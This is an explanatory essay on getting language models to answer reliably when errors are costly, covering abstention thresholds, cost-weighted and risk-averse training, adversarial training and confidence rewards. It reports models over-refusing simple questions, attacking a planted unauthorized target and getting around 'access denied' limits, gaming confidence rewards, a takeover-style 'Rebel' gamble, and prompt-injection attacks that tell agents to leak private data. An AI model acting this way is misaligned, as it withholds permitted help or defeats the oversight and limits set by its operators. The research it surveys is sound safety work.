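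In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv turned this idea into an algorithm and tested it on image classifiers. The algorithm guarantees, with high probability, that the error rate on the cases the system answers will stay below the chosen limit. But Geifman and El-Yaniv counted every error equally, so the permitted 1% could all be wrong drug doses. A developer could set a separate limit for drug questions, but would need enough labeled drug questions to estimate their error rate.

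The guarantee also assumes that future cases come from the same source as the labeled ones. When they don't, a threshold can fail, as an experiment by Moon shows. Small open-weight models answered factual questions and then judged, in a fresh conversation, whether their answers were correct. Moon adjusted these judgments to match the models' actual accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and then applied a 75% threshold to PopQA, whose questions range from famous subjects to obscure ones. On average, the models answered 29% of the PopQA questions and scored worse than if they had answered none. Adjusting the judgments on PopQA and applying the threshold to TriviaQA made the models too cautious. Moon's method did not include Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee, but the guarantee would have failed for the same reason. A hospital that tunes a threshold on last year's questions has the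 same problem when people start asking about a new drug.

Abstaining often means handing the question to a person, and the cost then depends on how good that person is. Suppose a pharmacist is right with probability $h$, and consulting one costs $c$ points in time and delay. Handing over earns $h - (1-h)L - c$ on average, which beats answering when

$$p < h - \frac{c}{1+L}$$

With a pharmacist who is right 95% of the time, $c = 2$ and $L = 99$, the model should hand over any question on which it is less than 93% sure. With $L = 1$, it should never hand one over, because the harm from the delay outweighs the benefit of the pharmacist's extra accuracy. The threshold never rises above the pharmacist's 95% accuracy, however bad an error would be. If abstaining were free and harmless, the threshold at $L = 99$ would be 99%.

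A fixed $h$ is a simplification, since the pharmacist may be excellent on common drugs and no better than the model on rare ones. In research on learning to defer, the choice of which cases to hand over depends partly on the expert's performance. Lei and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Mozannar and Sontag as an example. The pharmacist's performance may also fall if a cautious model sends them hundreds of questions a day.

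### What models do when they know the payoffs

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, a 2025 submission to the machine-learning conference ICLR, kept the questions fixed and varied the scoring. It tested three leading models of 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. In the harshest version, a wrong answer lost a point, while a right answer or a refusal scored zero. Answering could lose points but never gain them, so the models should have refused every question. GPT-4o refused 7%, Gemini 6% and Claude 42%.

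A model certain of all its answers would have lost nothing by giving them, but GPT-4o's scores elsewhere in the study imply that it got only about half of these questions right.

The researchers then replaced the science questions with a gamble. They told the models that one of four identical boxes held a prize, and offered the same payoffs for opening a box as for answering a question. The models declined 93% to 99% of the time when the expected payoff did not favor opening a box. In the samples of reasoning that the researchers read, the models calculated an expected value in 95 of 100 gambles but in only 4 of 100 answers to science questions, and the arithmetic in those four was correct.

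In one of the other outputs, where a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, a model put its confidence at 95% but declined to answer because "the potential loss outweighs the potential gain." Answering would have earned 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 points on average. So besides answering too often, models can also decline when they should answer, if the penalty is large and they don't calculate the average score.

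Splitting the task into separate queries improved scores. The model first answered the question, then rated its confidence, and finally saw the payoffs and decided whether to submit the answer. With a penalty of 8, the average score of six models on medical exam questions rose from −0.57 to −0.16, where 1 is perfect. On GPQA it rose from −3.47 to −1.31. Putting the same steps into a single prompt made little difference on average. But refusing everything scores 0, so even with separate queries the average model would have scored higher on both sets by never answering. On MMLU, an easier test of general knowledge, it scored just above zero, at 0.01.

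Newer models are still poor at declining to answer when they should. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered almost every question, including those from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test on which they were often wrong. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise found frontier models "effectively penalty-blind" when the penalty appeared only in the prompt, and turned to training as a remedy.

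Wang and colleagues also had a program decide whether to answer by comparing each model's stated confidence with the correct threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised every model's score. On a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty, Gemini 3 Flash went from −0.52 to −0.17 and GPT-5 nano from −0.69 to almost exactly 0. The scores remained negative because the stated confidence was far too high. Gemini's averaged 89%, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 50 percentage points. GPT-5 nano's result is also less impressive than it looks, because its average confidence was 51%, well below the 91% that a penalty of 10 requires, so the program must have refused most of its answers.

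Kalai and colleagues found that frontier models respond to stated payoffs. They attribute part of the problem to benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining, because guessing then never lowers a model's score. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it gets more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. Kalai and colleagues propose including the scoring rule with each question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain otherwise.

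Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were tested this way on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but still far too little. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, each scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. Models scored higher at each penalty when they were made to answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed.

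But an increase in abstention doesn't show that a model is following the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the prompt stated a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, though, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were mostly responding to the wording of the prompt.

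Moon also showed each model its own earlier answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give that answer. The small models still barely responded to the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond, but their abstention rates on their own answers changed by only about 3 points when the threshold rose. This fits the contrast between gambles and science questions. Some models can apply the rule when given the numbers, but don't apply it while they are also working on a question.

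These results are harder to reconcile with those of Yamin and colleagues, who got GPT-5-mini to catch more medical emergencies by telling it how much worse a miss was than an unnecessary referral. One possible reason is that GPT-5-mini had to choose between two recommendations, and post-training had probably not given it a strong tendency toward either. In the exam experiments, one of the options was to give no answer, which models rarely practice.

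### Does confidence affect the decision at all?

A model could ignore stated payoffs because it has no usable sense of its own confidence, or because it has one but doesn't connect it to the payoffs. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) gives good evidence that models do use confidence when they decide whether to abstain.

The researchers first gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options and no way to decline. It got 63.7% right, and they recorded the probability it assigned to each answer it chose, adjusted for calibration. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, abstaining, and a warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry." This time GPT-4o answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions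 it would abstain on far better than their difficulty or wording did.

GPT-4o was about equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 77%. That would be the right threshold if a wrong answer did about 3.3 times as much harm as a right one did good, and abstaining did neither. However, its chance of abstaining fell gradually, by only about 12 percentage points for a 10-point rise in confidence. Per 1,000 questions, abstaining prevented 229 wrong answers but also 337 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good.

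To test whether confidence caused the abstentions, the researchers altered it inside Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They calculated the difference between the model's average activations on 25 questions where it was confident and 25 where it was not. Adding this difference to the model's activations on 500 new questions made it more confident, and subtracting it made the model less confident. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when the researchers lowered its confidence most strongly and on 7.0% when they raised it most strongly. They estimated that about 67% of the effect came from shifts in confidence and 26% from a change in how the model used its confidence to decide whether to answer.

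The split between those two routes is less certain than the overall effect. The researchers defined confidence as how much the model preferred its best answer to abstaining, so the pattern may have acted partly on the tendency to abstain itself.

Gemma's confidence was also a poor guide to whether it was right. At the low-confidence setting, the model answered about a third of the questions and got 59% of those right. At the high-confidence setting, it answered 93% and got 54% of those right. Abstaining on most questions raised its accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, which would not make a system safe to use for drug doses.

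Kumaran and colleagues also told models which confidence threshold to use. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. At 80% confidence, it abstained half the time even when told to use a threshold of only about 46%. Gemma, given the same prompt, answered too readily, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then generated 20 rewordings of the prompt and used the most effective one. Thirteen of the 20 made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%. An operator who writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" therefore can't assume that the model will apply a threshold close to 90%.

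### When each question has its own cost

The payoff experiments applied the same penalty to every question in a test, whatever its subject. *UtilityBench* gives each of its 15,000 questions its own penalty, which is closer to the problem of making models most reliable where errors are worst. Half of the questions are answerable and come from 17 existing tests in areas such as medicine, law and programming. The other half, which a model should decline, come from AbstentionBench, an earlier collection of such questions.

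When the judging models compared questions in groups of four, they had to imagine an ordinary adult relying on a definite but wrong answer. At least two models judged each group, and others joined when they disagreed. Lei and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that gives every question a score $\eta$, which is higher if judges more often called its failure the worst. They turned the score into a cost:

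$$L_i = 2\,e^{\,\eta_i - \text{median}(\eta)}$$

The median question therefore has a penalty of 2 points, a figure Lei and colleagues took from research on how strongly people feel monetary losses compared with gains. Penalties range from 0.07 to 105, with an average of 5.1. They are less precise than they look, because the statistical model turns the consistency of the judges' choices into ratios of harm. If judges almost always agree that one question is worse than another, its penalty will be many times as high, even if they think it is only somewhat worse.

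The models' ranking of the questions is more trustworthy. Human judges broadly agreed with it (a correlation of 0.71), and not only because both placed medicine above trivia. When the researchers shuffled the models' scores among questions from the same source 9,999 times, the correlation never reached 0.71.

The benchmark deducts 2 points for a needless refusal, so the threshold for answering an answerable question is 51% when the penalty for a wrong answer is average. The threshold is 81% for a medical question with a penalty of 14.6, and 97% for the question with the largest penalty. For half of the questions it is zero or below, because a wrong answer loses no more points than a needless refusal. A model that followed the rule would therefore guess freely on many questions and answer a few only when it was very confident.

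The models' overall scores depended mostly on how well they declined unanswerable questions, which is largely why Gemini 3.6 Flash beat GPT-5.6 Sol despite answering fewer questions correctly. In the published results for all 20 models, overall scores have a correlation of about 0.76 with the share of unanswerable questions declined, and of only 0.13 with the share of answerable questions answered correctly.

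Letting models reason before answering made them better at the questions and worse at declining them. In four models, the changes in percentage points were:

| Model, with reasoning on | Correct answers | Correct refusals | Overall score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (high setting) | +15.3 | −16.0 | +0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +18.1 | −17.2 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | +7.3 | −8.5 | 0.00 |
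| MiMo V2.5 | +13.2 | −24.5 | −0.06 |

Lei and colleagues compared two ways of prompting models to be cautious. A short hint to answer only if they had enough information and were confident raised the scores of all four models tested, by 0.07 to 0.13. A longer instruction was to consider what would happen if they were wrong, and to be helpful when the consequences were minor and cautious when they were serious. This raised DeepSeek's score by 0.14 and MiMo's by 0.10, but Qwen's and GPT-5.6 Luna's by only about 0.01 or less.

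Lei and colleagues suggest that models struggle to estimate the consequences of a question in isolation. That may be part of the explanation, but models in other studies judged stakes fairly well when asked. The instruction is also a poor fit for the benchmark. It encourages models to be helpful on low-stakes questions, but half of the questions have no answer. The benchmark penalizes any attempt to answer those, even when the stakes are low, so a model could lose points by following the instruction.

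Models don't use all the relevant information available when they decide whether to answer. Lei and colleagues asked models to report their confidence on a sample of 3,000 questions, then ranked the responses by those reports instead of by whether the model answered or refused. Scores rose for every model tested, by 0.03 to 0.07.

### Caution without attention to the stakes

A high score on *UtilityBench* doesn't show that a model is more careful when more is at stake. A program that refused every question would earn 1 point on half of them and lose 2 on the other half, for an average of −0.5. The benchmark converts averages to a scale on which 0 is the worst possible performance, roughly a heavily penalized wrong answer to every question. Because −0.5 is far better than that, the program would score between 0.73 and 0.79, according to a rough estimate from the published formulas and the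 spread of penalties. That is about the same as the median model, at 0.75, and probably better than GPT-5.6 Sol, at 0.73.

Lei and colleagues' own comparison of Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol across subject areas is consistent with this. Each model seemed to have a broadly stable tendency to answer or refuse, and the losses from needless refusals did not grow noticeably in areas where errors were more serious. Gemini did better in those areas mainly because its usual caution was worth more there. Subject areas also differ in difficulty, so this is weak evidence about how either model responds to the stakes. A better test would compare refusal rates on answerable questions that are equally hard but differ in how serious an error would be.

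Gemini's caution led it to decline some simple questions. It wouldn't define hearsay, a standard legal term, or say what kind of drink two beverages were, although the text in front of it described both as cocktails. A lawyer who gets "I cannot answer" to the hearsay question can look it up in a minute, so a 2-point penalty may be too large for that refusal, but it could be far too small for refusing a question about chest pain in the middle of the night.

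Lei and colleagues give every refusal the same penalty because they assume that a support service with a fixed capacity handles the refusals. Each needless refusal takes up one place, and they show mathematically that this limit is equivalent to a uniform penalty. That is reasonable for a company with a help desk, but it leaves out the harm to the person waiting, which tends to be greater on questions where a wrong answer would also be worse.

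That link between the two harms changes the rule a great deal. Suppose going without an answer always does a fixed fraction $k$ of the harm of a wrong one, so that $C = kL$. The threshold becomes

$$p \ge (1-k)\,\frac{L}{1+L}$$

which stays below $1-k$ however large $L$ gets. If silence is half as harmful as an error, the model should give any answer that has at least an even chance of being right, including in an emergency. If silence does only 1% of the harm, the threshold can rise to almost 99%. Anyone who sets a threshold for medical questions therefore has to estimate $k$, and it will differ between a patient with a doctor in the next room and one with no doctor at all.

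Models that decline to answer can often still help the user. One *UtilityBench* question is which of four drugs is best for a 51-year-old woman with tremors in both hands. GPT-5.6 Sol chose propranolol and lost points because the question gives no diagnosis. Gemini replied that it could not answer and earned full credit. A doctor might say that propranolol is a usual choice if the cause is essential tremor, and then ask whether the woman has asthma, which can make the drug dangerous. The benchmark counts a necessary clarifying question as a refusal, so the question earns the same credit as a bare "I cannot answer," although it would help the woman much more.

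## Can training reduce the costliest errors?

Unlike stating a penalty in a prompt, training changes the model itself. It can teach the model facts it lacks, such as the dose of a rarely prescribed drug, or break a habit such as guessing when unsure. But ordinary training, like most tests, treats all errors alike. Researchers have tried to change that by giving more weight to examples where errors are most serious, training on the worst outcomes, searching for failures, and rewarding models for expressing uncertainty.

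### Giving costly examples more weight

Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which measures how wrong a model is on each example. For a classifier it is usually $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Cost-weighted training multiplies each example's loss $\ell_i$ by the cost $c_i$ of getting that example wrong:

$$\text{total loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\ell_i$$

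If training weights errors by harm, and a wrong dose is rated 100 times as harmful as a spelling mistake, the same loss changes the model 100 times as much on the dose example as on the spelling example. Showing the model the dose example 100 times as often would have the same effect on average.

Weighting the training examples works well when a model is too simple to get them all right, because the weights push its errors toward the examples where they matter less. A large neural network can often fit all of its training data, which leaves no errors to shift. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested what the weights do in that case. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each, and weighted one animal up to 256 times as heavily as the other.

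The weights strongly affected the networks' answers early in training, but the effect had mostly disappeared after 1,000 passes through the photographs. Byrd and Lipton compared 17 different weightings, taking a majority vote of nine networks for each, and on average 82% of the weightings agreed on the label of a test photograph. Networks trained with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. So by the end, changing the weighting made no more difference than changing the random starting point. BERT, an early language model, behaved the same way when they trained it to recognize paraphrases.

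A little algebra shows why. Suppose an example lies at distance $m$ on the correct side of the boundary between two classes, and $s$ is how steeply the model's confidence rises with distance. For an example the model gets right with high confidence, the weighted loss is approximately

$$c\,e^{-sm} = e^{-s\left(m - \frac{\ln c}{s}\right)}$$

Giving an example a cost of $c$ therefore has the same effect as moving it closer to the boundary by $(\ln c)/s$. For a cost of 1,000, that shift is 0.69 when $s$ is 10 and 0.069 when $s$ is 100. Once the network gets every training example right, training can keep reducing the loss by raising $s$, which makes the network more confident about every example and shrinks the shift toward zero. In the end, only the positions of the examples nearest the boundary matter. Byrd and Lipton took this idea from a 2017 proof by Soudry and colleagues, which covers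 simple linear models.

L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, keeps $s$ from growing and restored some of the effect of weighting. Stopping training early also preserves it. But the influence of a high-stakes example then depends on the strength of the regularization or the length of training, neither of which is related to harm. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later formally explained why the effect fades. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that when training stops after a limited number of steps, the benefit of weighting depends on how the weights change the margin (the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples) and how well they make the training data resemble the cases the model will face.

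Developers often fine-tune language models for only a few passes through the data, so weights probably do have some effect, including the doubled weights in the air traffic control method. But nobody can predict the size of the effect from the weights alone, so developers have to measure errors on the costly cases separately. The theory suggests that collecting new examples of costly cases is better than putting more weight on old ones, because new examples can move the boundary.

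### Training on the worst outcomes

Cost weights have to be set before training, whereas a tail objective focuses training on whichever outcomes turn out worst. The usual tail objective is conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. When higher scores are better, $\text{CVaR}_\alpha$ is the average score among the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes.

Suppose model A gives nine answers worth 10 points each and one harmful answer worth −20, while model B gives ten answers worth 6 points each.

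| Answers included in the average | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | −20 | 6 |
| Worst 50% | 4 | 6 |
| All | 7 | 6 |

Ordinary training, which maximizes the average over all answers, would favor A. Training on the worst half or the worst tenth would favor B.

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applied CVaR to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this form of post-training, a separate reward model trained on people's preferences scores the model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The CVaR version ranks the responses and learns from the low-scoring ones. With this method, the developer has to choose $\alpha$ before training. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a model whose $\alpha$ can be changed afterward. They added five sets of adjustable parameters,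 about 1% of the model's size, and a small network that mixes the sets according to the chosen $\alpha$.

Two of the tasks were to continue a text without toxic language and to continue a movie review as positively as possible. The results below compare the adjustable model with two models trained with a fixed $\alpha$. Toxicity should be low and positivity high.

| | Toxicity, worst 20% | Toxicity, worst 80% | Positivity, worst 20% | Positivity, worst 80% |
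|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the worst 10% | 0.105 | 0.086 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained on the worst 90% | 0.292 | 0.094 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable model | 0.105 | 0.083 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Training on the worst tenth cut toxicity among the worst responses by almost two-thirds compared with near-average training, without making the rest more toxic. In the movie reviews, it greatly improved the worst responses. The broader average for positivity fell from 0.89 to 0.79, but the review results varied so much from run to run that this drop could be chance. Stating the desired risk level in the prompt of an untrained model reduced toxicity among the worst fifth only from 0.46 to 0.39.

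These figures come from a model with 70 million parameters, tiny by current standards, although Liu and colleagues also tested models of up to 8 billion. A bigger problem for high-stakes use is that the method finds the worst responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts, so a recipe request counts as much as a question about an overdose. This makes bad answers rarer across all prompts, but doesn't make the model especially reliable on dangerous questions. To do that, a developer would have to look for the worst outcomes across all prompts together, and would still have to score them by how much harm they do.

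Failures also have to turn up in training before the model can learn from them. The smallest share in these experiments was 10%. If a model makes a terrible mistake once in 10,000 responses, training has to sample about 10,000 responses to include it once. Even then, the reward model has to give the mistake a low score. If it can't distinguish the right dose from a wrong one, it may score a confident wrong dose well, which keeps the response out of the tail. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reward models are imperfect and that training can exploit their flaws. They used another language model as a second judge, and its ratings mostly agreed with the original results, but they say that human ratings are still needed.

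### Searching for failures

Adversarial training makes rare failures more common in the training data. People or programs search for inputs on which a model fails, developers train the model on those inputs, and the search begins again on the new version.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They defined high-stakes reliability as having no catastrophic failures in deployment while still performing well on average. They assumed that people could recognize a catastrophe when they saw one but could not feasibly check everything the system did in deployment.

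The researchers used an injury in a story as a stand-in for a catastrophe. One model was given three sentences of fan fiction and generated a fourth. A second model, a classifier, was supposed to block the new sentence if it introduced a physical injury to any character. The researchers hired contractors to write passages that contained an injury but that the classifier scored as less than 5% likely to contain one, and used GPT-3 to paraphrase these passages. Later they gave the contractors a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The three methods produced about 19,000 training examples.

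After training on these examples, the classifier was harder to fool. The average time contractors needed to find a failure rose from 20 to 44 minutes without the tool and from 13 to 26 minutes with it. But the classifier did no better on ordinary text. In a test of about 100,000 story excerpts, 2,447 of which contained an injury, it missed two injuries before adversarial training and two afterward. With so few misses to begin with, the test could hardly have detected an improvement.

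The low miss rate came mainly from a very strict threshold. The system blocked any sentence with more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury, which meant also blocking about a quarter of the harmless ones. This hardly matters for stories, because the first model can write another sentence, and raters judged the filtered stories almost as good as unfiltered ones. A medical chatbot can also redraft an answer, but it can't replace a patient's question with a safer one.

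The team later concluded that it had fallen well short of its goal and that its first public account had been too positive. After publication, one researcher used the tool to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to let it through. Finding this failure took about 40 minutes. The team suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize the contractors' style. The instructions rewarded contractors for low scores, which encouraged them to write about ambiguous injuries, so the classifier trained on few serious ones. It also failed to learn the adversarial examples it was trained on. At an ordinary 50% threshold, it rated more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted examples harmless. Cost weights can lose their effect when a network fits its data too well, but this classifier was too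 small to fit the examples that mattered. The team recommended training on the worst failures and updating the model much more often.

OpenAI has since automated the search. It wanted to protect agents against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read, such as an instruction to send private data to a stranger. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacking model against a group of defending models. OpenAI rewarded the attacker for successful attacks, and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new methods. The training took as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. OpenAI then used the attacker to generate training examples for GPT-5.6.

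The attacker succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. An early version produced an attack that inserts fake text resembling the target model's own reasoning. This attack worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, but it works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of the attacker's direct attacks, which arrive in the user's own messages. Instructions planted in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI continued the same kind of training with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to planted instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18.

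Astra's improvement was smaller against attacks from outside OpenAI. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' resistance to attack, used 1,810 attacks from its own collection and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. The estimate was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. If the attempts were independent, the chance per attempt would be about 2.1% and 0.6%, an improvement of about three and a half times. The tests differ in several ways, but we would expect a smaller improvement here if the training helps most against attacks like those it used. Astra also differs from its predecessor in other ways, so some of the improvement may have another cause.

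A persistent attacker could still get past a model that resists 99.79% of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once.

These results are still much better than Redwood's. OpenAI used far more capable models and an attacker that kept adapting, much as Redwood had recommended. Prompt injection also suits the method because a program can easily check for success, such as whether an agent sent a file to the wrong address. A program can't tell whether a diagnosis is wrong unless someone supplies the right one. Training a model to respond well to a suicidal user likewise requires a standard such as clinicians' guidelines, and training it to avoid deleting data requires one such as a list of what the user authorized.

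### Rewarding doubt

Developers can't cover every question by correcting a model's mistakes one at a time, so it would help if the model also learned to say when it doesn't know. Scoring by accuracy alone discourages this, because a guess might earn points but "I don't know" never does. Kalai and colleagues found that the vast majority of popular benchmarks score answers this way. Developers also use benchmark results to choose training data, architectures and algorithms, so this scoring can encourage guessing even in models that aren't trained on the benchmarks.

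Making models answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed raised their scores when errors were penalized. It also lowered their accuracy, because some of the discarded answers were right, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

Kalai and colleagues propose scoring tests in a way that makes abstaining worthwhile. A developer could also use this scoring as a training reward and set the confidence threshold for answering according to how harmful an error would be, perhaps 50% for film trivia and 99% for drug doses.

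Another option is to have the model state its confidence and reward it for being honest. A proper scoring rule is one under which a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used it in the following reward, where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the model's stated confidence:

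$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

If the answer's true chance of being right is $p$, the average reward is

$$p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so the model does best by reporting its actual chance of being right. The first term grows with $p$, so the model also gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it reports 60% and 0.20 if it claims certainty.

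A model could be perfectly calibrated by giving an absurd answer and reporting zero confidence in it. With the Brier reward this earns 0, less than any honest attempt with some chance of success would earn on average. With the logarithmic score, another common proper scoring rule, the absurd answer can do better than an honest one. An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn an average of 0.60 for accuracy and lose about 0.67 on the confidence term, for a total of −0.07, compared with 0 for the absurd answer. Damani and colleagues proved that the method works for bounded scoring rules, which include the Brier score but not the logarithmic score.

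Qwen2.5-7B trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. Two-thirds of the questions had one or both of the necessary paragraphs removed, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. It was also tested on six sets of questions unlike those it had trained on. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. An AUROC of 0.50 is no better than chance.

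| | Accuracy reward only | With confidence reward |
|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | |
| Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| **Six unfamiliar sets** | | |
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The confidence reward almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and reduced accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. That is a large improvement for a small change to the reward. But an AUROC of 0.69 is modest, so the model would assign many wrong answers higher confidence than right ones. On unfamiliar questions, an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy would make a 90% confidence threshold nearly meaningless.

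The two approaches are closely related. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers an abstention reward that counts the model's answer only when its confidence is above a threshold. It shows that averaging this reward, suitably scaled, over random thresholds between 0 and 1 gives the same Brier reward. So a model trained on the Brier reward learns when to abstain at every threshold, with all thresholds weighted equally.

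Equal weighting is a drawback for high-stakes questions, because thresholds above 99% make up only 1% of the range. The earlier model that says it is 99% sure but is right 95% of the time loses an average of 4 points per answer when a wrong answer loses 99. The Brier reward deducts only 0.04², or 0.0016 points, for this overconfidence, so training does little to correct it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* notes that thresholds don't have to be equally likely, as long as all of them are possible. A developer could use strict thresholds more often, which would increase the penalty for small errors in confidence near 100%.

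Models can also learn to game some confidence rewards. Damani and colleagues had not shown this clearly in practice, but *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) demonstrated it on practical datasets. It also proved that any reward that resists gaming, in a weak sense, must include a component derived from the kind of abstention scoring that Kalai and colleagues describe. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier reward but also uses the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning to try to improve calibration without losing much accuracy.

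### From cheap cases to costly ones

Developers can't train a model by letting it poison real patients or destroy real companies' data, so they have to use low-stakes, simulated or past cases and hope that what the model learns carries over to new cases where errors would do serious harm.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, a 2026 paper, tested this with an extreme jump in stakes. It covers AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Such a system might prefer a modest payment for cooperating to a small chance of seizing far more by rebelling, if it valued each additional unit of money or other resources less than the last. But developers could afford to train this caution only on small sums.

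The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to choose cautiously between gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on far larger prizes, with stakes spanning 98 orders of magnitude. In this test, RiskAverseOOD, an option labeled "Cooperate" offered a better chance of a smaller prize, and "Rebel" a worse chance of an enormous one. Before training, the model chose a safe "Cooperate" option 2.45% of the time. Afterward it did so about 67% of the time with the most successful method and 46% with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Models from two other families showed similar effects, and the caution partly carried over from money to computing time and lives saved.

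That is an impressively large change for training on $100 gambles, but the model still took the risky option about a third of the time. Recognizing the cautious choice was easier than making it. The researchers also trained a reward model, which ranked suitably cautious reasoning above the alternatives in every pair.

RiskAverseOOD measures a model's attitude to risk, not its accuracy. The gambles state the prizes and probabilities, so the model doesn't need outside knowledge or an estimate of its own chance of being wrong. Models in an earlier experiment were good at declining bad gambles but still answered science questions they were likely to get wrong. Training on gambles might therefore not help a model that is unsure about a drug dose. The training and test questions also had nearly the same form, while a real emergency may look nothing like the low-stakes cases a developer used.

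OpenAI has some evidence that restraint can carry over to a situation less like those in training. It gave models very difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier, unauthorized target in the equipment that ran the test. Training had penalized cheating on other tasks, but OpenAI had not designed any training exercises to resemble this one. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target 55.4% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But in another test, where models met mostly low-stakes restrictions such as an "access denied" message, Astra tried to get around them 19% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that even though Astra never attacked the target in one test, it may not respect every boundary, and a conveniently planted target may look like a trap.

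Caution is more likely than knowledge to carry over from one subject to another. Training a model on trivia may teach it to express uncertainty, which could help when someone asks about an obscure drug interaction, but it can't teach the model what the interaction is.

### Refusals and lost ability

All these methods can make a model worse at ordinary work. Damani and colleagues trained a version of their model on mathematics, first showing it 500 examples of how to analyze its own uncertainty and then applying reinforcement learning. This version had the best calibration, but its accuracy on unfamiliar subjects dropped significantly, possibly because the examples had overwritten some of what it had learned earlier. The version trained without the examples kept its accuracy.

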